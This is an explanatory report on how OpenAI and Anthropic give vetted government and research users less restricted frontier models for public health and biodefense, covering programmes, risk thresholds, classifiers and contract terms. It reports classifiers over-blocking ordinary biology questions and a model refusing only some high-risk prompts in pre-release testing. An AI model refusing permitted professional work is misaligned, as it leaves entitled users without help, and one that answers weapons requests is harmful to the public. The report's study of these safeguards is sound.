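# Government partnerships for frontier AI in public health and biodefense

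## What is vetted access, and why do health and defence agencies want it?

Under vetted access, an AI company gives a model, or a less restricted version of one, only to users who have passed a review. The companies usually call this "trusted access". It applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, block much advanced biology in their public models but offer more to approved scientists. Some of those scientists work for governments, where they track outbreaks, develop vaccines or do other biodefense work. Biodefense means preventing, detecting and responding to natural, accidental or deliberate biological threats.

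### Why public models turn biologists away

Suppose a hospital reports a cluster of severe respiratory infections, and a public-health laboratory sequences the virus from twenty patients. The team wants to know who probably infected whom, and whether any change in the genome could help the virus spread, weaken vaccine protection or cause the standard test to miss it. A vaccine team urgently needs the answer to the second question, but an attacker could use it to learn which changes matter. Such knowledge is called dual-use because it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, and the wording of the question doesn't show which the asker intends.

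If the team puts its questions to a public model, the model may refuse because its developer trained it to decline certain requests. Or a classifier, an automated filter that is often a smaller AI system, may judge the request or the answer dangerous and block or flag it. Refusals and classifiers are both safeguards, meaning measures that limit misuse of a model. Other safeguards include monitoring, access controls and contract terms.

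Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026, shows how imprecise these tools can be. When a classifier flags a question, the system sends it to a less capable model, a switch Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average across all subjects. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later explained that the company had deliberately launched the model with a filter that caught almost every biology question, including harmless ones. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers. Anthropic defended the decision by saying that a more precise filter would have delayed the public release for all users by weeks or months.

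In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, took comments from internal and outside experts, and retrained it. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's own testing. The change mostly helped clinicians and people asking about symptoms, lab results or coursework. Questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

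Anthropic sets its filter with a safety margin, so it catches some questions that are almost certainly innocent. Better training can shrink that margin, but it won't help with legitimate questions about subjects Anthropic means to block. The outbreak team's question about spread and vaccine protection is probably one of these, and even a perfect classifier would stop it. Much legitimate medical research also involves such subjects. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and, in another of Anthropic's examples, the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. When Anthropic offered grants for research on rare diseases, it told applicants that projects likely to run into its biology classifiers might qualify for exemptions.

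OpenAI has the same difficulty, and acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims. Relaxing the safeguards for everyone is not an obvious solution, though, because a model that readily helps honest users can still answer many dangerous requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release on a mixture of benign, dual-use and high-risk prompts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model responded correctly to 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, where the best models refuse more than 90%.

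Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for singling out biology among the possible misuses of AI, which also include fraud and hacking. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have weakened the material obstacles that used to protect everyone by default. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* likewise argues that the need for laboratories, equipment and trained staff still hinders attackers, but less than it did. One remaining obstacle is synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA or RNA to order check orders and customers for signs of danger, but American screening rules don't bind the whole private market.

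### Checking the user as well as the question

If a company can't tell from a question who is asking or why, it can check the user. In an early version of this, Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers. Its staff vetted these users by hand, looking at whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with company policy and how well it protected its information.

OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes a fuller arrangement, in which an approved institution gets stronger capabilities for clearly beneficial work. In return, it accepts controls on its users, monitoring, and the company's right to narrow or withdraw access. For governments, OpenAI refers to bounded missions and authorised users, which is close to what security engineers call least privilege, the rule that each user gets only the access the task requires.

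Vetted access takes different forms. Anthropic sells one model under two names. Fable, for the public, has the full biology safeguards, while Mythos has looser ones and is available only to vetted users. OpenAI built a separate life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, and restricts who can use it. Vetted users can still face limits under either arrangement. OpenAI's special access programme allows more detailed answers in dual-use areas but still blocks anything associated with weaponisation.

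Governments get access to AI models either to use them or to test them, and the two are easily confused in news reports. With access for use, an agency does its own work with the model. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, for example, is examining how OpenAI's tools could help its scientists identify promising drug candidates. With access for testing, a government body measures what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, often before release. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do this under voluntary arrangements with the companies. Testers may need a version with the safeguards removed, because refusals would otherwise hide some of the model's capabilities. A testing agreement doesn't give a health agency a tool to use, and a government can have either kind of access without the other.

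### How a company decides that a model needs limits

OpenAI and Anthropic each test new models against thresholds they wrote themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two levels, High and Critical. An internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two levels, CB-1 and CB-2, where "CB" stands for chemical and biological.

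| Threshold | Whom the model could help | What it could help them do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A novice with a basic technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert; or nobody, if the model can run the whole process through connected equipment | Develop a highly dangerous new threat; in the automated case, produce a regulated or new one |
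| Anthropic, CB-1 (non-novel weapons) | People with, say, an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 (novel weapons) | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Develop and use a new weapon with potential for catastrophic harm |

The lower thresholds are nearly the same, except that OpenAI requires the help to be meaningful compared with what a novice could have done with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The upper thresholds differ more. OpenAI asks whether the model could enable an expert to produce something new, or could do the job without people, while Anthropic asks whether the model can replace the human talent whose scarcity now holds such projects back.

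When a model reaches High, OpenAI requires strong protection against misuse before releasing it, and strong security against theft. At Critical, the 2025 text commits the company to halt development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. For models at CB-1, Anthropic uses real-time classifiers, controls over who gets exemptions, rewards for reporting ways around the defences, and security against model theft.

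Both companies first acted on the lower threshold in 2025, as a precaution. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, it switched on a stricter tier of protection, then called AI Safety Level 3, because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons. OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on its own. The company's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes it as the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology. OpenAI treated GPT-5 the same way in August, while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. "Treated as High" therefore means that the company couldn't rule out the danger, not that anyone had demonstrated it.

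By late 2026, models routinely reached the lower threshold, High, and the debate had moved to the upper one, Critical. OpenAI treated the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 as High in biology and chemistry. In September it gave its first Critical rating for cybersecurity, to GPT-6 Astra, but still released the model broadly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the model's extra protections.

In June 2026 Anthropic ruled that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September, though the evidence in the system card is mixed. The model scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology knowledge, where human experts average 0.221. But the biologists who probed it for dangerous help gave it a median of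 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which means that it saves an expert meaningful time. Reviewers found guessed figures, overconfident plans and few new ideas, and the mistakes tended to go uncorrected unless the user knew enough to object.

In a defensive exercise from the same evaluation, biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from those of the plant-disease specialists, and seven of the nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Five teams are a very small sample, and the exercise produced only written plans. But the result suggests why the upper threshold is so awkward. Anthropic fears that a model could make up for the specialists a weapons team lacks, and a short-staffed public laboratory would like the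 same help.

Anthropic placed the same extra restrictions on Mythos 5.1 as on Mythos 5, although it judged that neither had crossed the CB-2 threshold. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next pair, which kept the split between a public and a vetted version. The Belfer Center objects to basing such decisions on company frameworks, because these are voluntary and follow no common standard, and competition could weaken them.

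### The agencies and their reasons

In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) watches for disease nationally and supports state and local health departments when an outbreak starts. The laboratory with the twenty virus samples might well send its data there. CDC staff also track emergency-department visits and wastewater data, and a model could help them read these sources together and spot a cluster sooner. The Belfer Center notes that public-health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread.

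The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds much of US biomedical research and keeps GenBank, a public archive of genetic sequences. GenBank records often lack details about the patients or their treatment. The Belfer Center cites work in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, helped to find the published studies behind these records and extract the relevant data.

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) handles the medical side of federal emergencies, including the national stockpile of medicines. Its Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to take medical countermeasures through the late, expensive stages of development. These are vaccines, drugs, diagnostics and devices for use against biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threats. A model might help BARDA's staff compare candidates or go through trial data, but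 it can't run trials or build factories. OpenAI itself says that progress in biology depends on laboratories, materials and manufacturing.

The Department of Homeland Security is more concerned with deliberate attacks. In 2003 it set up BioWatch, a network of air samplers in large cities, and its biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland analyses evidence from suspected attacks. A model might save experts time when they compare a suspicious sample with many known strains. The Defense Department has to protect troops against agents that most civilians will never encounter, so it pays for detectors, protective equipment and drugs with almost no commercial market. It also relies on outside centres such as the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. OpenAI reports that the laboratory intends to use GPT-Rosalind to screen altered enzymes faster for treatments and countermeasures.

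The Energy Department belongs in this group because of its national laboratories. Livermore and Los Alamos, both nuclear-weapons laboratories, have their own supercomputers, secure sites and biologists. Livermore already combines AI, simulation and laboratory tests to design countermeasures, so it would be adding a frontier model to a working system. Its scientists could test the model's suggestions in the laboratory, which is important because its output is sometimes a guess.

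In Britain, the UK Health Security Agency does much of what the CDC does, including sequencing pathogens during outbreaks. The Medical Research Council funds research, as the NIH does, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory at Porton Down works on protection against chemical and biological weapons. Britain has no single agency quite like BARDA.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) raises money from governments and foundations to develop vaccines that commercial developers neglect. Its 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready within a hundred days of a new pandemic threat being recognised, so saving even a week in choosing a vaccine design matters a lot. Choosing a design involves asking which parts of a dangerous virus matter most, and a public model may well decline to answer. OpenAI has given CEPI access to GPT-Rosalind to support the mission.

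## Which programmes exist, and who has been admitted?

CEPI got its access under OpenAI's announcement of 29 May 2026. OpenAI had already been loosening its biology safeguards for selected customers, and it has since opened more routes, each with its own entry conditions. Anthropic took longer to let biologists use its strongest model and has said much less about who is using it.

### OpenAI's first routes for biologists

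The special access programme for life-science research is probably the oldest route. OpenAI doesn't give a start date, but its description of the programme refers to the system card for ChatGPT agent, which suggests that it took its present form in or after July 2025. Only "select institutions" that already have a service agreement with OpenAI can join, and they must ask their account representative for an application. OpenAI then considers each applicant's biosafety and security controls and its intended use of the models. Admitted institutions can use a less restricted version of OpenAI's ordinary services, but don't get a model made for biology.

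OpenAI launched a model of that kind, GPT-Rosalind, on 16 April 2026 for work in biology, drug discovery and translational medicine (turning laboratory findings into treatments). According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), customers could use it in ChatGPT, in its coding tool Codex, or through the API, which lets customers' own software send requests to the model. At first OpenAI accepted only American organisations with an Enterprise contract, the kind it sells to large customers. They paid nothing extra during this trial period, which OpenAI called a research preview, and The Decoder reported that using the model didn't count against their existing credits or tokens, the units in which OpenAI meters usage.

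Applicants had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have rules and oversight to prevent misuse, and restrict the model to approved staff on a secure system. OpenAI's *Request access* form for the preview also required them to designate a person accountable for safety and have a clear process for reporting misconduct. A large drug company with a compliance department can probably meet these conditions more easily than a county health laboratory can, even if their work is equally useful. The first customers OpenAI named were the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific, and the Allen Institute, a research organisation.

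OpenAI also had a partnership with Los Alamos to explore using AI to design proteins and catalysts. Scientists without approval to use OpenAI's specialised model could still use a free plugin that connects the company's ordinary models to more than 50 public databases, literature sources and biology tools.

### Two kinds of biodefense access

Six weeks after the launch, OpenAI extended GPT-Rosalind to biodefense in two ways. One is Rosalind Biodefense, a programme that sponsors outside developers building defensive tools. The other makes the model available to selected US government and allied partners for their own public-health and biodefense work. A government agency can therefore use GPT-Rosalind for biodefense without being part of Rosalind Biodefense.

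OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites applications from universities, nonprofits, small and medium-sized companies and "government-affiliated" teams, so a public laboratory with a tool to build could apply. OpenAI's list of suitable subjects includes models of how an epidemic spreads, early detection, synthesis screening and non-pharmaceutical interventions, which are measures such as masks and ventilation that slow an outbreak without drugs or vaccines. Applicants must explain why AI is useful for the project, what success would look like and how they will share the results. OpenAI accepts qualified applicants from any country and gives priority to those with a clear plan for making the work widely available. Developers who are admitted get free use of the model through the API, and OpenAI has promised to help them launch their products.

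Fourth Eon Biosecurity was among the first developers to join. It builds screening systems for laboratories and companies that handle biological materials, starting with orders for synthetic DNA. The simplest screening compares an order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms, which works badly on a designed sequence that resembles none of them. Fourth Eon tries to judge what the ordered sequence would do. Its co-founder Gary Abel said the organisation was excited to "test" GPT-Rosalind in this work, so in May it was still finding out whether the model helped.

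On the government side, OpenAI named three institutions, and they weren't all at the same stage:

- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's search for drug candidates was part of a wider look at how AI tools could help its scientists interpret data and connect designs with simulations and experimental results.
- The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory planned to do its enzyme screening by building GPT-Rosalind into a protein-engineering platform, which it also wanted to use to characterise emerging biological threats.
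- CEPI was receiving access for its vaccine work, including work on the Ebola outbreak then under way.

The CEPI case was the most urgent of these. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the World Health Organization declared the outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda a public health emergency on 17 May. The cause was the Bundibugyo strain, which had no licensed vaccine.

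It is unclear whether Livermore was using GPT-Rosalind. Buntz wrote that the laboratory was pairing the model with its supercomputers to design and evaluate countermeasures. OpenAI's announcement describes Livermore's existing countermeasure work and then quotes Shankar Sundaram, head of the laboratory's Bioresilience Incubator, on a collaboration to examine "advanced AI tools", but neither the description nor the quotation names GPT-Rosalind. Given where the passage appears, Livermore may well have been using the model.

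Livermore belongs to the Energy Department, the Applied Physics Laboratory is part of a university, and CEPI is an international coalition, so none of the three is a federal health agency. OpenAI told Buntz on background (without attribution to a named official) that it had briefed the White House and several federal agencies and was moving to bring in agencies concerned with public health. Buntz's report doesn't name the agencies.

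Buntz also listed OpenAI's other government work that year: a $200 million pilot with the Defense Department, deployments at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and a deal to distribute its products through Amazon's cloud service for government. These arrangements don't necessarily include access to GPT-Rosalind. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available for government work in August, through a version of ChatGPT Enterprise authorised under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services. But OpenAI warns customers in *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* that a subscription doesn't automatically bring access to the biology model, so an agency could have thousands of staff on ChatGPT and nobody approved for GPT-Rosalind.

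### What approval adds to the public model

On 3 June OpenAI published the system card for a new version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5. That month it also opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* names the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk as a user. Organisations without an Enterprise account could now work in a space that OpenAI manages, which helped smaller institutions, though they still had to pass the review.

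OpenAI made the new version by training GPT-5.5, its main model at the time, on more life-science material. Most of the gains were small. On OpenAI's own tests, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 27.5% in medicinal chemistry, against 25.1% for GPT-5.5, and 21.6% in genomics and quantitative biology, against 20.4%. The gain was larger on a test about real laboratory procedures, where it scored 63.2% against 55.8%.

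GPT-Rosalind-5.5 differs from GPT-5.5 more in its willingness to answer than in any of these scores. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the company trained the model to answer sophisticated biology questions that GPT-5.5 is apt to refuse, but still to refuse malicious requests that would help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI relies mainly on vetting customers to prevent misuse. It treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, but below Critical.

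One drawback for biodefense users is that OpenAI didn't train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 specifically on virology. It did worse than the ordinary GPT-5.5 on a set of questions about failed virology experiments. It also trailed GPT-5.5 Pro, which can use roughly ten times as much computing per answer, in the virology and threat-related tests. The public-health team with the twenty virus samples might therefore get no better information about its virus from GPT-Rosalind than from the public model. But GPT-Rosalind would be less likely to refuse to discuss the virus, which could matter more to the team than a few points on a benchmark.

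### The June action plan

OpenAI published its biodefense action plan on 4 June, the day after the system card. The plan treats GPT-Rosalind and Rosalind Biodefense as the first steps in a longer effort, and it covers threats to agriculture and ecosystems as well as to people. It has five pillars:

1. Equip defenders through trusted access. OpenAI would give its stronger biology models to government science teams, national laboratories, defence-science organisations and other suitable groups. This pillar includes Government Trusted Access, the name OpenAI gave to its route for public bodies.
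2. Accelerate medical countermeasures. OpenAI would choose projects in which expert partners can check the model's output and take a good result further.
3. Build earlier warning systems. Models might help to interpret metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample without looking for one particular pathogen, or combine signs from clinics, farms and the environment.
4. Strengthen diagnostics, preparedness and response. Possible uses include planning for emergencies, allocating scarce supplies and developing better respirators and clean-air technology. OpenAI proposed trying the models in exercises before relying on them in a crisis.
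5. Measure impact, risk and resilience. OpenAI would test for dangerous capabilities and also for actual benefits to defenders, and publish general findings where this wouldn't help an attacker.

Of the plan's five pillars, access was the furthest along, because OpenAI had already started admitting partners. Much of the rest depends on governments, which OpenAI asks to identify priority threats, pay for places where scientists can test AI-supported work, make procurement easier and expand manufacturing. These requests are reasonable, but the plan contains no budget, deadlines or numerical targets, and it doesn't name any agency that had agreed to do its part.

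The plan is more specific about which partnerships OpenAI wants. The mission should clearly be defensive or benefit the public, the partner should bring relevant expertise or operational ability, and the project should be small enough to evaluate. Experts must review the results. OpenAI also excludes dangerous gain-of-function research (broadly, work that makes a pathogen more harmful), using the definition in a US executive order.

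In the plan, OpenAI asks others to judge its work by outcomes such as faster scientific response and earlier warning, not by the number of new programmes. That is the right standard, but it makes the plan's lack of targets more of a problem, because nobody can tell how much faster or earlier would count as success.

### From free trial to paid product

The research preview of GPT-Rosalind ended on 11 September, and it became a regular product for eligible organisations worldwide, with published prices from 5 October. The May announcement included a promise of sponsorship for the developers in Rosalind Biodefense but no information on what government partners would pay, which matters to a health department with a tight budget.

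OpenAI also said in September that eligible organisations would keep getting the latest Rosalind models. This saves laboratories from reapplying every few months, but it means that an organisation OpenAI approved for one model may later receive a considerably more capable one.

On 15 October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* introduced the Rosalind Academic Plan, under which the company sponsors access for eligible labs and provides research tools. Only labs at American universities can apply. Other organisations need an Enterprise or Business agreement, unless they get access through one of the biodefense routes.

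OpenAI published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) on 30 October, less than five months after the June card for the previous model, version 5.5. The company had changed some of its biological tests. The new set includes tests on how coronaviruses enter cells and on how well altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy hold together, neither of which had its own test in the June card. So OpenAI was now measuring some virus-related abilities more directly, which matters to biodefense users and to anyone worried about misuse.

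Another tier, described in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, lets vetted organisations use the company's mainline models for biological work, including public health and the development of countermeasures. An applicant must prove its identity and show that the research fits its institution's mission. OpenAI directs applicants who need its most capable biology models to GPT-Rosalind instead. This tier closely resembles the older special access programme, and OpenAI's descriptions of the two don't explain how they are related. A public laboratory that wants help with biology may therefore have trouble working out which of the several programmes to apply to.

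### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Mythos is Fable with looser safeguards and, unlike GPT-Rosalind, has had no extra training in biology. According to Liu's blog post on the September versions, *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Mythos is for vetted people and organisations whose work runs into the restrictions on either cybersecurity or life sciences. A vetted biologist gets the strong model's answers to questions that would otherwise go to a fallback model. At the June launch, the fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8 (Fortune, 2026).

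Companies in Project Glasswing, an invitation-only cybersecurity initiative, got Mythos before biologists did. About 200 firms, including Apple, Google, Cisco and Nvidia, had access through it by early June, and Anthropic had scheduled Mythos 5 for the same initiative. In June the US government ordered restrictions on the new models, and Anthropic suspended all access to Fable and Mythos. The government then allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, citing the news site Semafor, reported that these were more than 100 institutions, including government agencies. ERP Today's *life sciences AI* reported that Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations after the government lifted the restrictions.

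These figures are weak evidence about biological use. An agency on the June list received Mythos to protect computer networks, and may have had no permission or desire to use it for work on biological viruses.

Meanwhile, most biologists had more limited access, because the August change to Fable's classifier left professional biology blocked. When Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, it limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models. Standard seats were free for a year and larger ones cost $15 a month, and any researcher could apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. But credits pay for usage and don't remove the biology block, so a laboratory could have plenty of them and still be unable to put its most important question to Anthropic's best model.

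To remove the block, a biologist needs Mythos, which is available to them through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Liu listed it among the access programmes that Anthropic announced with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said it was setting up access for life-science professionals "in partnership with the US government", and that it had enrolled the first participants and expected to admit more soon. It didn't say who they were, how many there were or whether any worked for a government. It also didn't say which part of the US government was its partner. This matters because a health agency would probably care most about getting useful tools to researchers, while a security agency might worry more about who else could get them.

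Anthropic has a separate partnership with the Energy Department under the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in science. According to Anthropic, Claude can support early-warning systems for pandemics, help to detect biological threats and speed up drug development, and it can draw on fifty years of the department's research. Most of this describes what Claude could do, and isn't evidence that the department's biologists already use it in these ways or have access to Mythos for this work.

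### Google, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have also signed agreements that let the US government's CAISI test their models before release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which relies on a CNBC report. That brought the number of frontier developers with such agreements to five. The agreements are for testing, so they don't show whether Google, Microsoft or xAI offers health agencies anything like GPT-Rosalind.

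### What the companies left out

OpenAI has been the more open of the two, but its list still has large gaps. The May announcement, the June system card and the action plan all mention government partners, but none identifies a federal health agency, such as the CDC, that had received GPT-Rosalind. They also omit how many organisations had applied, how many OpenAI had turned away and how many people were using the model.

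There may be good reasons for some of this secrecy. An agency might not want to reveal which AI system it uses for sensitive work, and a public list of approved users would give targets to anyone who wanted to steal their accounts. But the companies could publish the number or broad types of approved government bodies without naming them. Without a number, it is hard to judge whether "select partners" means three institutions or fifty.

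| Programme | Model | Eligible users | Cost | Government's role | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, special access for life-science research | Less restricted versions of ordinary models | Selected institutions with a service agreement | No separate price given | None described | Probably 2025 or later |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Mainline models | Vetted organisations | No separate price given | Public bodies can apply | No start date given |
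| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | GPT-Rosalind, now in version 6 | Organisations that pass review; at first only in the US | Free in preview; published prices from 5 October 2026 | None needed | 16 April 2026; worldwide from June |
| OpenAI, Government Trusted Access | GPT-Rosalind | Selected US government and allied partners with approved missions | No price announced in May | User of the model | 29 May 2026 |
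| OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense | GPT-Rosalind through the API | Outside developers of defensive tools, in any country | Free | Government-affiliated teams can apply | 29 May 2026 |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Academic Plan | GPT-Rosalind | Eligible labs at US universities | Sponsored by OpenAI | None described | 15 October 2026 |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos | Vetted life-science professionals and organisations | No price given when the first participants joined | Partner in setting up access | September 2026, with Mythos 5.1 |

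## How does an agency get access, and under what conditions does it work?

The public-health laboratory with the twenty virus samples could request GPT-Rosalind through the ordinary application for institutions or through Government Trusted Access. A public laboratory may well end up on the government route, but OpenAI has explained hardly any of it. The ordinary application, which OpenAI has described in some detail, gives a better idea of what the company checks.

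### From application to first login

Under OpenAI's customer guide, any verified member of an organisation who has authority to represent it can apply. The applicant signs in, selects the organisation, describes the research and intended use, and reviews the data-handling options.

A public laboratory should have little trouble showing a suitable mission. OpenAI's form for the research preview gave improving public health and strengthening biodefense as examples of work with a clear public benefit. The use case needs more thought, because OpenAI later checks users' activity against the purpose it approved. A reviewer can't tell much about the risk from "research on infectious disease", but a laboratory that writes "analysis of this winter's respiratory virus" may have to go back to OpenAI when the next outbreak involves a different disease.

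The identity checks come next. During the preview, the person submitting the form had to show a government ID and give basic information about the organisation. For applicants outside government, OpenAI also verifies the business and runs compliance screening, which usually means checking names against sanctions lists and similar records. These checks can expose a fake company, but they reveal little about whether a real laboratory is carefully managed. This is partly why OpenAI also wants a named person to be accountable for safety.

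The clearest description of that person's job is in OpenAI's terms for a related programme, Trusted Access for Biology Research, which covers its mainline models. The terms describe a named lead who watches for insider threats and oversees how staff use their access. The same clause covers channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, and background checks where appropriate. This work is closer to a security officer's than a biosafety officer's, though a laboratory might naturally give it to the latter. A small public laboratory may not have a security officer.

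OpenAI then reviews the application as a whole. It considers whether the mission is legitimate, whether the use case is credible, how well the organisation governs its research, and whether the organisation can control access safely. The guide contains no deadline for a decision and no explanation of how OpenAI weighs these points.

The review also determines how much access the organisation gets. By late 2026, OpenAI had divided GPT-Rosalind into two tiers. The Discovery tier is for everyday scientific work such as reading the literature, analysing data and planning experiments. The Research tier is for what OpenAI calls frontier biological work, and an organisation approved for Discovery has to go through another review to use it.

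After approval, an owner or administrator of the organisation's OpenAI account must accept the terms, acknowledge the prices and authorise activation before anyone can use the model. In a large institution's workspace, the people in charge then add staff by email address and turn the model on only for a chosen group. A user with several roles has access if any one of them allows it, so a scientist who changes teams could keep using the model through a forgotten role.

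OpenAI approves the laboratory and checks the applicant's identity, but the published steps don't include OpenAI checking each scientist the laboratory adds later. This is sensible up to a point, since a laboratory knows its own staff far better than OpenAI can. But it means OpenAI often has to rely on the laboratory to say who is asking a question.

### What the customer signs

OpenAI publishes the contract terms for Trusted Access for Biology Research on its application form. GPT-Rosalind has its own security requirements. The June system card mentions them but does not give their wording, so the published terms are only a guide to what a GPT-Rosalind customer signs.

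Under these terms, a customer can use the models only for the activities in its approved application. OpenAI accepts a wide range of work, including public health, vaccine and diagnostic development, biosafety and regulatory compliance. The customer must report any material change to the information it gave OpenAI, and giving false information is a serious breach of contract. The customer must also report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. This is a short deadline for a public agency, which may have to consult its lawyers and security office before reporting.

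OpenAI keeps much more freedom for itself. It can suspend or end access "in its sole discretion" without a refund, demand more documents, and add new conditions. It can also change the terms by posting a new version online, which customers accept by continuing to use the service. Software contracts are often written this way, but a health department could lose the tool when it is relying on it, and the biology terms themselves contain no notice period or right of appeal.

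Only one clause treats governments differently. It requires customers to cover the cost if their misuse of the access leads a third party to make a claim against OpenAI, but it exempts government bodies that can't legally promise this. Purchasing law may require other changes when the customer is a federal agency.

### How the government route differs

OpenAI's May offer to US government and allied partners was limited to "approved public health and biodefense missions". The June system card also listed biosafety and biosecurity as suitable subjects. The action plan is no more specific about the conditions. OpenAI asks for bounded missions, authorised users, strong data protections and expert review of the model's scientific results.

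The last of these isn't among the published criteria for ordinary customers, but it makes sense for an agency, whose mistakes can affect a whole population. If the outbreak team's analysis with GPT-Rosalind indicated that a mutation was causing the standard test to miss infections, a virologist would need to confirm this before the agency told hospitals to change tests.

| | Ordinary applicant | Government applicant |
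|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Eligible organisations in any country | Selected US government and allied bodies |
| Purpose | Legitimate research with a clear public benefit | An approved mission in public health, biosafety, biosecurity or biodefense |
| Organisation checks | Business verification and compliance screening | Not published |
| Review of results | No published requirement | Experts review the model's scientific output |
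| Data protection | Depends on the product and contract | "Strong", with no published standard |
| Who approves the mission | OpenAI | Not published |

OpenAI hasn't explained what "approved" means, though it is the most important word in the government criteria. OpenAI may approve each mission itself, or it may expect a ministry or the White House to vouch for the agency first. It also hasn't defined "allied", and a county health department can't tell from the criteria whether it is the kind of government body OpenAI means. OpenAI may reasonably prefer to settle such questions case by case while it has few government partners. It is still odd that a public-health agency has to ask what it must prove when a private biotech company can find out without asking.

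A government-affiliated team that wants to build a tool can apply to Rosalind Biodefense instead. The application resembles one for a research grant. OpenAI asks who will do the work, when and where, and what the team could achieve with different amounts of funding. It also asks about biosecurity and access controls, and limits each answer to 2,500 characters, or roughly 400 words. OpenAI reviews proposals as they arrive. It doesn't give rejected applicants detailed feedback, but they can revise and resubmit.

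None of these descriptions includes a faster review for emergencies. An agency that waits until an outbreak to apply could therefore spend the outbreak's first days or weeks on the application.

### Why so much depends on the review

OpenAI protects its public models with trained refusals, automated blocking and account monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls the safeguards on the July 2026 public models the company's "most robust yet".

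For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI removed some of this protection. It trained the model to answer sophisticated biology questions and chose not to use automated monitors to block answers in real time. The model still refuses weapons requests, and OpenAI still looks for misuse after the fact, but OpenAI calls trusted access "the primary safeguard".

If the outbreak team asks its question about vaccine protection, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 should answer it. Software may flag the exchange, and a specialist may review it after the team has its answer.

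The same model should refuse anyone who openly asks for help with a weapon. Its trained refusal is the only thing that would stop the answer at that moment, and SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol showed that such refusals are far from perfect. GPT-Rosalind is a different model and may do better or worse.

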